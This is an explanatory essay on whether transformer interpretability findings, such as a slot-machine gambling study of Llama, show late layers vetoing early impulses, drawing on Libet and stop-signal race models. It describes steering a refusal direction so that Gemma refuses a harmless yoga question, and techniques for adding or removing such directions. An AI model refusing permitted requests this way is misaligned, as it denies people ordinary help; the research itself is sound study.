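# Can interpretability findings be read as late-layer vetoes of early impulses?

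## How a language model turns layers of computation into a choice

A language model can play a simulated slot machine by reading a description of the game each round and answering "Bet" or "Quit". Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) reported in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* that, in one such model, internal features linked to risky play sit in earlier layers than features linked to stopping. The question is whether the evidence on language models supports reading this as inhibition, in which a later process vetoes an early impulse to bet.

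A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a passage, it assigns every item in a fixed vocabulary a probability of coming next, and a program picks one according to those probabilities. The models in these studies are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers that share the same design. In the slot-machine study, the text is a short prompt that gives the win rate (30 per cent), the payout (three times the bet), the current balance and the results of the last five rounds, and ends with a request for a decision. Each dollar bet returns 90 cents on average, so a player who only wants to keep the money should quit at once.

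### From text to a running sum

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The splits can be odd. One of Meta's Llama models splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues note in *PatchLens* (2026). For each token, the model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) called the token's embedding. The Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters has 32 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, according to *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025). Lee and colleagues examined the 3.1 version of this model.

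Each layer has two parts. Attention brings information from other tokens' vectors into the current one, and only from tokens that stand earlier in the text. A feedforward network then works on each token's vector by itself. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result, so that the vector is a running total, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. For a 32-layer model, the decomposition that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) give in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* comes to this:

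x₃₂ = x₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a₃₂ + m₃₂)

Here x₀ is the embedding of the last token in the prompt, each a is what one layer's attention adds at that token, each m is what its feedforward network adds, and x₃₂ is the final state. (The formula leaves out a step that rescales the vector before each part and before the final scores.)

To get a prediction from x₃₂, the model multiplies it by one last matrix, the unembedding, which holds a vector for every token in the vocabulary. The product is a score for each token, its logit. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which yields probabilities that sum to 1. Adding the same amount to every logit changes nothing, so only the gaps between them matter. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) spells out the useful consequence that the difference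 between two logits equals the difference between the two log probabilities. For the slot machine:

probability of "Bet" ÷ probability of "Quit" = e^(logit of "Bet" − logit of "Quit")

Since the final state is a sum, so is each logit, and every layer makes its own direct contribution to the gap. Take an invented model with two layers and a vocabulary of two words:

| Stage | Score of "Bet" | Score of "Quit" | Gap | Probability of "Bet" |
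|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Layer 1 adds 2 to "Bet" | 3 | 1 | +2 | 88% |
| Layer 2 adds 3 to "Quit" | 3 | 4 | −1 | 27% |

The model picks a word only from the last row, so it never acts on the 88 per cent, which is the figure it would produce without layer 2. The two additions would give the same sum in either order, but order matters in a real transformer because layer 2 computes its addition from the state layer 1 left behind. The scores alone don't show whether layer 2 added 3 points to "Quit" in response to the 2 points for "Bet" or would have added them anyway.

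Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components remove information by reading it from the stream and adding its negative.

### Reading the prompt and generating the answer

One run through all the layers is a forward pass. The first pass covers the whole prompt, and the model predicts the next token at every position, even where the prompt already supplies the next word. Only the prediction at the last token is used to start the answer. The program picks a token from that prediction, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete. Philosophy graduate students who tried these methods in a workshop run by Lincroft and colleagues found the predictions inside the prompt confusing, understandably, since a chat window shows only the finished reply.

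"Before" can mean either in an earlier layer or earlier in the text. Attention in layer 20 uses layer 19's output at the current and earlier tokens. Within one pass, information moves up through the layers and forward through the text, never back to an earlier layer. The last layer's output can reach the first layer only in the next pass, as a written token.

If a model's answer begins with "Bet" or "Quit", a single forward pass produces the choice, and an impulse and its veto would both have to fit inside that pass. A model that writes out its reasons first goes through many passes before it chooses. In one of Lee and colleagues' games, GPT-4o-mini wrote about the payout and about balancing the size of its bets against the risk of losing before it announced a bet of $20. In such a reply, the model could change course in the text, where people can see it.

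### How training adds refusal

Refusal is the other behaviour that could be described as a veto, and it comes from training. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine what each layer computes) to make the model better at predicting the next token in its training text, which was about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3. This makes the model good at continuing all kinds of text, including harmful text, but it doesn't make the model an assistant that reliably declines harmful requests.

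Developers teach a language model to refuse harmful requests by training it further after pretraining. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes two kinds of further training. In supervised finetuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. Direct preference optimisation uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. When the examples include harmful requests followed by "I can't help with that", training makes such replies more likely. The resulting chat model usually obeys benign requests and refuses harmful ones. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied this pattern in 13 openly available models.

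The signal in this training depends on the words of the answer, but the adjustments can fall on weights in any layer. The procedure therefore doesn't restrict its changes to the late layers or make a late veto the expected result. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a paper from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compared a model before and after this stage. After it, concepts related to safety appeared in the model's internal states while it was still processing the user's message, before it began to reply.

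Quitting a slot machine is one of two permitted answers, so it is not refusal in this sense. A model may favour it without any training aimed at gambling.

### Four tools for looking inside

Researchers can read the residual stream with probes and sparse autoencoders. They can also change it with activation patching or steering and watch what happens to the output.

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property from the model's internal activity. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, researchers record a layer's states on positive and negative sentences, train the classifier to separate them, and test it on sentences left out of the training. A probe for gambling might predict from the state after layer 10 whether the answer will be "Bet". High accuracy shows that the information is present at that point, but not that the model uses it.

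Another readout, the logit lens, needs no training. It applies the model's own unembedding to the state at an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers. This method produced the 88 per cent in the table. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the layer-20 state at the word "Tower" in a sentence about the Eiffel Tower ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. Later layers may overwrite whatever ranks first, so the lens does not reveal the model's final answer.

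Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) deal with a different difficulty. The separate numbers in a 4,096-number vector seldom mean anything by themselves, and a model may represent far more concepts than the vector has places. An SAE is a second network, trained to rewrite a layer's activity as a few items from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, in the dictionary. Each f is the strength with which that feature is active, and b is a constant. Nearly all the f's are zero for any given token, because training penalises activity as well as rewarding a close reconstruction. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained an SAE with about 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, and fewer than 300 of them were active on an average token. One was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages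 and on pictures of it.

An SAE learns features without being given labels for them. Hussein, Raval and colleagues explain in *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) that researchers label a feature afterwards by collecting the texts on which it is active and having a language model name what those texts share. A label such as "risky" or "safe" can therefore describe when a feature is active, but researchers need a separate test to find its effect on the answer. The SAE's reconstruction of the model's activations is also only approximate.

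Activation patching is one such test. It replaces part of the model's internal activity with values from elsewhere, in the simplest case from a run on a second prompt. Lincroft and colleagues use "The Eiffel Tower is in", which leads to "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which leads to "Rome". They run the model on each prompt, then run the Colosseum prompt again with the state at one layer and one token replaced by the state from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes to "Paris", that state was enough to carry the difference between the prompts into the output. The model may still have worked out the city in earlier layers.

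Researchers can also replace a single feature instead of a whole state, and the new value can be an average over many runs. Lee and colleagues did both. They set a feature to its average value in games that ended in bankruptcy, or in games that the model quit, and measured how often the model then stopped.

In steering, researchers add a direction to the residual stream or remove one, then check whether the model's behaviour changes. Arditi and colleagues subtracted a model's average state on harmless instructions from its average state on harmful ones. They then added the difference while the model answered harmless instructions. Asked for three benefits of yoga for physical health, Google's Gemma 7B refused on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. So the direction can produce refusal, but showing that the model relies on it in ordinary use, and at comparable strength, takes further evidence.

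### Early and late in a 32-layer model

There is no fixed convention for where the "early" layers end. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* offers one division, supported by some measurements of Claude models with a refined version of the logit lens. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts were mostly noise. Through a long middle stretch, they were words for abstract concepts related to the text, and in the final few layers they switched to the token the model was about to produce.

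The first of these boundaries also appeared in a test that did not depend on the lens. The researchers blended the embeddings of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and varied the proportions. In early layers, the internal state changed smoothly with the blend. From about a third of the way through the layers, it stayed close to one country or the other and jumped between them at a threshold.

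In a 32-layer model (numbered 0 to 31), the same division would make about layers 0 to 10 "early", the last three or so "late", and the rest "middle". These boundaries are approximate, because the transitions are more gradual in some models and may not fall at exactly the same depth in Llama as in Claude.

Authors often use "early" and "late" much more loosely. Lee and colleagues recorded features only in layers 25 to 31. They describe all seven as later layers, chosen because high-level processing and decisions happen there, but call layers 25 to 28 "earlier" when comparing them with layers 29 to 31. That is correct as a comparison, but 25 layers, more than three quarters of the network, have already added to the stream before layer 25. A risk feature found there is therefore early only relative to the layers near it.

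Because the residual stream is a running sum, its state at layer 29 still contains whatever layers 0 to 28 added and no layer removed. A feature that an SAE detects there may therefore have been added many layers earlier.

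## What would count as an impulse and what would count as a veto

A map that places the risky features in layers 25 to 28 and the safe features in layers 29 to 31 shows their order. The inhibition account also requires earlier layers to form a tendency to act and later layers to cancel it.

An impulse, in this account, is an internal state that would produce the act if nothing later countered it. A recording of the model's activity can't by itself settle whether a state is an impulse, because the definition concerns what would happen if any later opposition were removed. Some of the later layers do the ordinary work of turning a half-finished state into a word, and a test has to keep that work intact. To test a state at layer 26, researchers would have to remove whatever opposes betting in the later layers, leave the rest running, and see whether the answer becomes "Bet". The logit lens skips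 all the later layers, so it removes that work along with the opposition.

A veto is a later process that responds to an impulse and cancels it. The process must run differently when the impulse is absent, and it must change the choice rather than only register the impulse. Psychology has a similar standard. An inhibitory process "should countermand an initiated action or thought", according to *Cognitive Control*, an essay on inhibitory control. The mere absence of an unwanted action is therefore no evidence that anything inhibited it.

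For the slot machine, the inhibition account consists of four premises:

1. Order: states that promote betting come in earlier layers than states that promote quitting.
2. Tendency: the earlier state would by itself lead the model to bet.
3. Causation: the later state changes the choice when the model runs normally.
4. Cancellation: the later state does so by responding to the tendency to bet, and not by adding a vote that it would have cast anyway.

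For refusal, "bet" becomes "comply with a harmful request" and "quit" becomes "refuse". If all four premises are true, the model has an impulse and a veto in the sense just defined. Each premise needs its own evidence, because the order premise can be true when the tendency premise is false, and the first three can all be true when the cancellation premise is false. The words "when the model runs normally" exclude effects that appear only under strong steering.

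### Four things that resemble a veto

A state can represent danger without pushing the model towards anything. A feature that is active on texts about gambling losses would probably get the label "risky", yet it might make the model more likely to quit. If the early risk features are like this, the tendency premise fails and there is nothing to veto. If late safety features represent danger without affecting the choice, causation fails. Lee and colleagues found a similar gap in a revised version of their slot-machine study. A readout from SAE features predicted how riskily the model was betting but did not change the bet, while adding a direction built from the model's own wagers (high-bet rounds minus low-bet rounds) did.

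A later layer can also outweigh the earlier ones by addition. Suppose it computes that each dollar bet returns only 90 cents and therefore adds points to "Quit". The result looks like inhibition because the probabilities must sum to 1, so raising the probability of "Quit" lowers that of "Bet", even if the score for "Bet" doesn't change. In neuroscience, *Dynamic Neural Deactivation Bridges Direct and Competitive Inhibition Processes* draws a related distinction between direct inhibition, which actively blocks something specific such as an intrusive thought, and competition-induced inhibition, in which one input loses out because another gets priority. Competition-induced inhibition occurs, for example, when someone follows one conversation in a noisy room.

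Or the model may choose between the options from the start, in which case it inhibits nothing. Filevich, Kühn and Haggard (2013), in *There Is No Free Won't*, had to design an experiment around this possibility, since people who decide early not to act prepare no action to inhibit. They therefore told participants to press a key as fast as possible on 43 per cent of trials, and paid them 3p whenever such a press beat their average from the previous block. This was meant to keep a quick press prepared at all times. The slot-machine prompt offers "Bet" and "Quit" side by side. A model could compare them over many layers, and features for betting might appear slightly before features for quitting without betting ever being the default.

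Finally, something may block the input, so that no tendency forms. The psychological dictionary quoted in *In Opposition to Inhibition* uses "suppression" both for preventing a process from beginning and for preventing it from continuing once begun, but only the second is a veto. Models of how people and monkeys stop an eye movement also differ in what is inhibited. *Cognitive Control and Automatic Interference in Mind and Brain* (Bompas, Campbell and Sumner, 2020) describes a "blocked input" model, in which a stop signal cuts off the excitatory input to the unit that drives the movement. *Production, Control, and Visual Guidance of Saccadic Eye Movements* describes a network in which a STOP unit inhibits the GO unit itself, and this network fits the data only if the inhibition is late and strong.

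In a transformer, attention would be the natural place for a block. If attention doesn't carry the payout size from its position in the prompt to the last token, the payout can't create a push towards betting there, so later layers have nothing to cancel.

### Addition and cancellation with numbers

Outweighing is especially hard to tell from a veto because the two can give the same answer. In the invented two-layer model described earlier, layer 1 gave "Bet" 2 points and layer 2 gave "Quit" 3. At least two rules for layer 2 would produce these scores. An adding layer always gives "Quit" 3 points, while a cancelling layer gives "Quit" 1 point more than layer 1 gave "Bet".

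The rules come apart once the early push changes:

| Layer 1 adds to "Bet" | Adding layer gives "Quit" | Probability of "Bet" | Cancelling layer gives "Quit" | Probability of "Bet" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 27% | 3 | 27% |
| 4 | 3 | 73% | 5 | 27% |
| 0 | 3 | 5% | 1 | 27% |

With a push of 4, the adding layer still contributes 3 points, and the model now usually bets. The cancelling layer raises its contribution to 5, and the output doesn't change. With no push, the cancelling layer contributes only 1 point. That point doesn't depend on the push, so only 2 of the layer's 3 points in the top row are cancellation. A real layer could easily combine a fixed contribution with cancellation.

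Deleting layer 2 while leaving the push at 2 raises the probability of betting to 88 per cent under both rules. Order, tendency and causation therefore hold in both versions of the model, which differ only in cancellation. Likewise, if removing a late safety feature increases betting, the result supports causation but does not test cancellation. To test cancellation, researchers have to change the early push and measure what the later layer itself contributes.

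The measurement is messier in a real transformer than in the table. Each part of a layer rescales the vector before reading it, so a bigger push towards "Bet" shrinks everything else in the vector that the next layer reads. An adding layer might change its contribution a little for that reason alone. A sensible control is to add an equally large change in an unrelated direction and check whether the later layer reacts just as much. A veto might also have a threshold and do nothing until the push is strong enough, so testing only one size of push could miss it. The layer can cancel the push by adding points to "Quit" or by taking them from "Bet", and either counts as a veto as long as the amount depends on the push.

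### Libet's veto

The word "veto" comes to this debate from research on voluntary movement. In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act* (1983), Libet, Gleason and colleagues asked people to flex their fingers or wrist whenever they felt like it while watching a spot of light circle a screen once every 2.56 seconds. After each movement, participants reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. Scalp electrodes recorded the readiness potential, a slow voltage change that builds up before voluntary movements, and forearm electrodes recorded when the muscle became active.

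The researchers had data from five people and averaged the recordings over series of 40 movements. In series where every movement felt spontaneous, the readiness potential began about 350 milliseconds before the reported wish to move. Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain starts to prepare such an act unconsciously. At the end of the paper, they added that a conscious "veto" could still abort the act, since the wish came 150 to 200 milliseconds before the muscle became active. Some participants had mentioned dropping an urge and waiting for another one.

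In *Do We Have Free Will?*, Libet (1999) later proposed a theory of free will in which the conscious will can stop voluntary acts but doesn't start them. He put the conscious wish to act at about 150 milliseconds before muscle activity, after correcting for a bias in how people time events. That leaves about 100 milliseconds for a veto, because in the last 50 the motor cortex is already activating nerve cells in the spinal cord.

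The order of events is the best supported part of this picture. The evidence that anyone vetoed a spontaneous urge was weaker, because muscle activity triggered the recording, so urges that produced no movement went unrecorded. For those cases, Libet had only the participants' reports. In another experiment, people prepared to move at a prearranged time and vetoed the movement 100 to 200 milliseconds beforehand. A large readiness potential preceded the veto, which Libet took as a sign that they were preparing to act. But Reimer (2022) points out in *What does it mean to inhibit an Action?* that the experimenters had explicitly instructed them to veto, and a person who knows that she will stop may never have intended to move.

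The readiness potential may also not be a tendency to act. *Tracing the neural trajectories of evidence accumulation and motor preparation processes* describes a model in which the potential reflects random fluctuations in the brain's motor circuits, and a movement starts only when these cross a threshold. On this model, the early part of the rise need not be a decision under way, and some rises could fade without a veto. In recent experiments cited in *Consciousness, decision making, and volition*, the potential seems to appear before arbitrary choices but not before more deliberate ones.

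### The point of no return

To test whether people can cancel a movement after the readiness potential has begun, an experimenter has to interrupt them at the right moment. Schultze-Kraft and colleagues did this in 2016 with a duel between a person and a computer. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, a review by their group, describes the experiment.

Ten participants won a point if they pressed a floor button with their foot while a light on a screen was green, and lost one if they pressed it after the light had turned red. In stage one, the light turned red at random times, and the researchers used the brain recordings to train a classifier to predict presses. In stages two and three, the classifier ran live and turned the light red when it detected a coming movement.

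The participants won about two thirds of the trials in stage one, but only about one third once the computer could predict them. In roughly 20 per cent of the later trials they pressed the button on red and lost a point. In another 15 per cent they began to move but stopped before pressing. In the remaining third or so, the light turned red and they showed no sign of moving.

Participants rarely moved if the light turned red more than 200 milliseconds before the muscle would have become active, although the readiness potential began more than 1,000 milliseconds before muscle activity. If the light turned red later, they couldn't avoid starting to move, though they could sometimes stop before the button went down. The researchers call this limit of about 200 milliseconds the point of no return, and expect it to vary from trial to trial. *Probing for Intentions* reports that Matsuhashi and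 Hallett had earlier put it at about 130 milliseconds. Seeing and reacting to the signal presumably takes up some of the interval, so the limit for a veto without an outside signal might be later.

In the trials without any movement, either the participants had cancelled a movement early, or they had not been about to move and the computer had raised a false alarm. Such trials were about as common when the light turned red at random, so false alarms were a serious possibility.

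Two checks suggest that at least some of the ambiguous trials were real cancellations. In 40 per cent of the trials in stages two and three, the computer recorded its prediction silently and left the light green until the participant pressed the button. Many of these predictions came more than 200 milliseconds before the movement, so the computer could apparently detect a movement that early. The researchers also found a change in brain rhythms that accompanies preparation for movement and has a different source from the readiness potential. It appeared in the ambiguous trials but not when the light had turned red at random in stage one.

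The silent trials come close to providing the evidence the tendency premise requires, because they show what follows the early brain state when no signal to stop arrives. For a language model, the equivalent would be to leave the early state in place, disable only the supposed veto, and see whether the model bets. The next section covers stop-signal experiments, where the signal to move also comes from outside and its timing is easier to control.

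### Whether a veto has causes of its own

If the brain starts a movement unconsciously, it may start the veto unconsciously too. Libet took this objection seriously. His own research suggested that people become aware of something only after about half a second of suitable brain activity, which is longer than the interval available for a veto. The psychologist Max Velmans accepted that voluntary choices begin unconsciously but argued that they can still be free, a view he developed in *Preconscious Free Will*. Libet rejected this view because we do not hold people responsible for what they do unconsciously. He proposed instead that unconscious processes may supply the factors behind a veto but need not determine the decision itself. He offered no experimental evidence for this, but noted that none ruled it out.

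Filevich and colleagues then looked for brain activity that precedes a decision to hold back. On some trials, a coloured cue told participants whether to press a key at once or after the shortest possible delay, and on others it left the choice to them. The researchers compared brain activity in the 150 milliseconds before the cue appeared, when participants didn't yet know which kind of trial it was. In two of the three 50-millisecond windows, the activity was larger before free choices to press at once than before free choices to wait.

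This is modest evidence against a veto that has no prior cause. It rests on 13 people and on average differences, and the participants delayed a press rather than cancelling it. The researchers also counted the slower half of each person's free-choice presses as delayed, so some of these may have been slow presses rather than decisions to wait.

However, the objection doesn't weaken the inhibition account. Libet needed a veto that earlier processes don't determine, but on the inhibition account a veto must depend on the impulse, because otherwise it wouldn't be a response to it. In a transformer, the weights and incoming states fully determine what each layer adds, including any veto.

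### What the metaphor adds

Reimer argues that the word "veto" suggests a person acting on her own brain. Libet's agent, he writes, is like a driver who can only brake. Schultze-Kraft and colleagues reject Libet's idea of an immaterial will, but they compare the brain's preparation to a row of falling dominoes from which the participant might still remove one. In Reimer's view, this comparison still treats the person as separate from her brain.

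He thinks a simpler description is enough. Someone about to throw a banana peel into a bin notices that it has no bag and stops. She intended to throw the peel, and now she intends to hold still. In her brain, the signals for stopping may well have overridden the signals for throwing, but she herself did not step in to block them.

A language model that quits the slot machine could contain the same kind of mechanism. The four premises require two internal processes, one of which responds to the other and cancels its effect, but they don't require anyone to do the vetoing. Saying that the model wanted to bet but restrained itself identifies the model with its late layers and treats the early ones as something it has to control. Nothing in the architecture supports this, since layer 5 is as much a part of the model as layer 30 and both add to the same running sum.

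The metaphor also implies that the impulse is bad and the veto is good. Libet welcomed this association and remarked that most of the Ten Commandments tell people what not to do. The definitions don't require it, so a late process that cancelled an early tendency to quit and kept the model betting until it went bankrupt would also be a veto.

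## The race model of stopping in people

In a stop-signal experiment, people respond to something on a screen as fast as they can, and occasionally have to cancel the response at short notice. In a common version, they press the left key if an arrow points left and the right key if it points right. On about a quarter of trials, a tone follows the arrow and means "don't press". The time between the arrow and the tone is the stop-signal delay (SSD). People can usually stop if the tone comes almost at once, but they press anyway if it comes just before the finger moves.

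Because the tone is rare and unpredictable, participants have a reason to prepare a press on every trial. The experimenter also knows exactly when the instruction to cancel arrives. Libet's experiments on spontaneous movement had neither of these advantages.

### The race

In 1984, the psychologists Gordon Logan and William Cowan described this behaviour as a race. The arrow starts a go process, which ends in a key press, and the tone starts a stop process. If the stop process finishes first, it cancels the press; otherwise, the person presses the key.

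The time the stop process takes to finish is the stop-signal reaction time (SSRT). In the simplest version of the model, which Matzke, Verbruggen and Logan (2018) set out in *The Stop-Signal Paradigm*, this time is constant. The stop process then always finishes SSD + SSRT after the arrow appears, and a response escapes if it comes sooner:

probability of responding = F_go(SSD + SSRT)

Here F_go(t) is the proportion of go times shorter than t, which researchers take from ordinary trials without a tone. Suppose that a person's go times follow a normal distribution with a mean of 500 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 100, and that her SSRT is 200 milliseconds:

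| Stop-signal delay (ms) | Stop process finishes at (ms) | Responses that escape | Mean time of escaped responses (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 400 | 16% | 347 |
| 250 | 450 | 31% | 386 |
| 300 | 500 | 50% | 420 |
| 350 | 550 | 69% | 449 |

The inhibition function is the percentage of escapes plotted against the delay. It rises because a later tone gives the go process a longer head start.

The height of this curve depends on how quickly someone responds as well as how quickly she stops, so it does not by itself measure stopping ability. If the same person slowed to an average of 550 milliseconds, only 31 per cent of her responses would escape at a delay of 300, although her stop process was no faster. Participants do slow down when they expect a tone, so *A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions* (Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues, 2019) recommends telling them not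 to wait for it. With the original go times and a longer SSRT of 250, 69 per cent would escape at the same delay. With both the slower go times and the longer SSRT, 50 per cent would escape, as before.

More variable go times make the curve flatter. If the standard deviation were 150 instead of 100, escapes would rise only from 25 to 63 per cent over the four delays in the table.

### Why escaped responses are fast

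The last column of the table contains a prediction that researchers can check. At a delay of 300 milliseconds, the stop process finishes at 500 and cancels every response that would have taken longer. The responses that escape all come from the faster half of the distribution. For normally distributed go times, their mean is

mean go time − standard deviation × φ(z) ÷ Φ(z)

where z is the number of standard deviations by which SSD + SSRT exceeds the mean go time, φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at that point, and Φ(z) is the area to its left. At a delay of 300, z is 0, and the mean is 500 − 100 × 0.399 ÷ 0.5, or about 420 milliseconds.

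The escaped responses are 80 milliseconds faster than ordinary ones, even though the go process runs no faster on those trials. The gap should widen as the delay gets shorter, because the stop process then finishes earlier and only the very fastest responses escape it.

### Estimating the stop-signal reaction time

A successful stop produces no response to time, so researchers have to infer the SSRT from the responses that escape. They usually lengthen the delay by 50 milliseconds after each successful stop and shorten it by 50 after each failure, which keeps the escape rate close to 50 per cent.

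Verbruggen and colleagues recommend using the race equation to work backwards from the response rate on stop trials to the SSRT. In their example, a participant has completed 200 ordinary trials and has responded on 45 per cent of the stop trials. The time of the 90th fastest ordinary response (45 per cent of 200) is then taken as the time when the stop process finished. If that response took 490 milliseconds and the average delay was 290 milliseconds, the SSRT would be 200 milliseconds.

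A simpler and more popular method subtracts the average delay from the average go time, but its estimates are too long when a few very slow responses raise the average.

The real SSRT presumably varies from trial to trial, and Logan and Cowan's full model allows for this. The centre of the inhibition function stays at the mean go time minus the mean SSRT, and its variance is the sum of the variances of the two times. In the worked example, a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds in the SSRT would increase the function's standard deviation from 100 to about 112 milliseconds. If the SSRT is also normally distributed, about 19 per cent of responses would escape at a delay of 200 milliseconds, instead of 16 per cent.

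### Two kinds of independence

All these calculations use go times from trials without a tone in place of go times on trials with one. This is valid only if the tone doesn't affect the go process, an assumption called context independence. The model also assumes stochastic independence, which means that on any given trial, knowing how long the go process takes doesn't help predict how long the stop process takes. This assumption would fail if people were slower at both going and stopping whenever their attention wandered.

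Both assumptions allow the same factor to affect both processes. Matzke and colleagues point out that a harder go task, for example, could lengthen the average go time and the average SSRT.

Stochastic independence fits poorly with the definition of a veto as a process that responds to an impulse. In the race model, the tone starts the stop process, which does not depend on how far the go process has got. The stop process can therefore cancel an impulse without responding to it. The experimenter links the two processes by sounding the tone after the arrow.

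Researchers usually check the assumptions by comparing escaped responses with ordinary ones. If the escaped responses are slower on average, Verbruggen and colleagues advise against estimating an SSRT.

### Slow escapes at short delays

At a delay of 100 milliseconds, the person in the worked example should respond on only about 2 per cent of stop trials, and those responses should average about 263 milliseconds. Bissett, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Severe violations of independence in response inhibition tasks*, used data from 675 people in 25 experimental conditions and found that the responses people fail to stop at such short delays tend to be slower than ordinary responses. They compared each of these responses with the ordinary response on the trial just before it, so that gradual changes in speed over the session would not distort the result.

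On average, the escaped responses were slower at delays under 200 milliseconds and faster at longer ones. Escapes at short delays are rare, and the slowing was statistically significant in only 6 of the 25 conditions taken separately, but it was also significant when all the conditions were analyzed together. The pattern held for tones and visual stop signals, and for hand and eye movements.

Short delays were common in these data, with 53 per cent of stop trials having delays of 200 milliseconds or less. When Bissett and colleagues left out delays under 200 milliseconds, the estimated SSRT became shorter in 24 of the 25 conditions. This also changed the conclusion that people stop faster when stop signals are more frequent, which was true only of people whose delays were mostly short.

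*Proactively Adjusting Stopping*, however, reports four checks for violations, including the one from Bissett and colleagues, and none revealed any. In that experiment, frequent stop signals did make stopping faster. The go task was very simple, with arrow keys that matched the arrows on the screen, which may explain the difference.

*The Difficulty in Numerical Computation Impacts Motor Decisions in a Stop‐Signal Task* gives further evidence for the same conclusion. For the easiest number comparisons, escaped responses were 62 milliseconds faster than ordinary ones, a statistically significant difference. For the hardest, they were only 21 milliseconds faster, which was not significant.

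In a much larger sample, from a study of adolescent brain development, *Design issues and solutions for stop-signal data* found the predicted order on average, with escaped responses taking 456 milliseconds and ordinary ones 543. But 524 of the 8,464 participants showed the reverse. The true number may be higher, because averages over all delays can hide violations at the short ones.

### Failures, weak stops and shared capacity

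Sometimes the stop process may not start, perhaps because the participant misses the tone. These trigger failures would explain why some people respond even when the stop signal appears with the arrow. In the worked example, almost no responses should escape at a delay of zero, but about 10 per cent would if the stop process failed to start on 10 per cent of trials. At a delay of 300 milliseconds, the same failures would raise the escape rate from 50 to 55 per cent, and a researcher who ignored them would estimate an SSRT of 213 milliseconds instead of 200.

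Trigger failures cannot explain the slow escapes, though. When the stop process does not start, the go process runs alone, and the response should take only as long as an ordinary one.

A weak stop process could slow a response without preventing it. Bissett and colleagues simulated this by weakening the inhibition on some trials at every delay. The simulations reproduced the slow responses on failed stop trials at short delays, because weak inhibition that starts early has more time to slow the go process. If this is right, discarding the short delays doesn't solve the problem, since the two processes interact at longer delays too.

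Recordings from monkeys are evidence against partial braking, at least in one part of the brain. Pani, Giarrocco and colleagues (2018), in *Visual salience of the stop signal affects the neuronal dynamics*, varied how easy the stop signal was to see while they recorded from the dorsal premotor cortex, which helps prepare reaching movements. On successful stops, the preparatory activity began to drop about 136 milliseconds after an easy signal and about 215 milliseconds after a harder one, and the drop was less steep after the harder signals. The monkeys responded despite the signal on 48 per cent of trials with the easy signal and on 74 per cent with the hardest.

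With the harder signals, escaped responses were not always faster than ordinary ones. Yet the activity before an escaped movement was no lower than before a comparable movement on a trial without a stop signal, although a weak stop process should have reduced it at least slightly. This evidence comes from only two monkeys, and the interference could have occurred in another brain area.

Going and stopping may also compete for the same limited capacity, as Verbruggen and Logan (2015) argue in *Evidence for capacity sharing when stopping*. In the first of their four experiments, participants judged whether a digit was larger or smaller than 5. On a quarter of the trials, a coloured shape appeared beside the digit. If the shape matched a cue such as "RED CIRCLE", participants had to drop the response to the digit and report where the shape was; otherwise they had to ignore it.

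For half of the 192 participants across the experiments, the shape or pattern that meant "stop" never changed. For the others, it changed every trial or every four trials, so they had to keep applying a new rule. Going and stopping depended on each other much more in the second group. Escaped responses had less of a speed advantage over ordinary ones, and irrelevant shapes disturbed the digit task more. Working out whether a signal means "stop" takes much more work than recognizing a plain tone that always does, and it apparently interferes with the response people are preparing.

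### Races between dependent processes

Colonius, Jahansa and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Dependent Race Models for the Stop-Signal Paradigm*, show that slow escapes can appear when context independence holds and stochastic independence fails, so they don't necessarily mean that the tone interferes with the go process.

In an invented example, a participant is alert on half the trials, with a go time of 400 milliseconds and an SSRT of 150. She is tired on the other half, with a go time of 600 and an SSRT of 450. At a delay of 200, the stop process finishes at 350 on alert trials and prevents the response. On tired trials it finishes at 650, after the response has escaped at 600. Ordinary responses average 500 milliseconds, so the escaped ones are 100 milliseconds slower, even though the tone has no effect on the go process. At a delay of 300, every response escapes and the difference disappears.

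The published example uses continuous distributions and a correlation of 0.9 between the main components of the go and stop times. It produces violations that shrink as the delay grows, much like those in the data. A correlation that strong may not be realistic, but the example shows that we can't tell from slow escapes alone which assumption has failed.

Giving up context independence can also make a race model impossible to refute. If the go process may change in any way when a tone sounds, the model can fit any result. Colonius and colleagues note that researchers can avoid this by specifying how the go and stop processes work and interact.

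### Two ways to stop the go process

The race model specifies when the stop process finishes but not how it prevents the press. Most researchers agree that stopping involves some active inhibition. In brain-stimulation studies that Matzke and colleagues cite, stopping suppressed muscles that had no part in the task as well as those about to move. A go process that simply faded would be unlikely to suppress uninvolved muscles.

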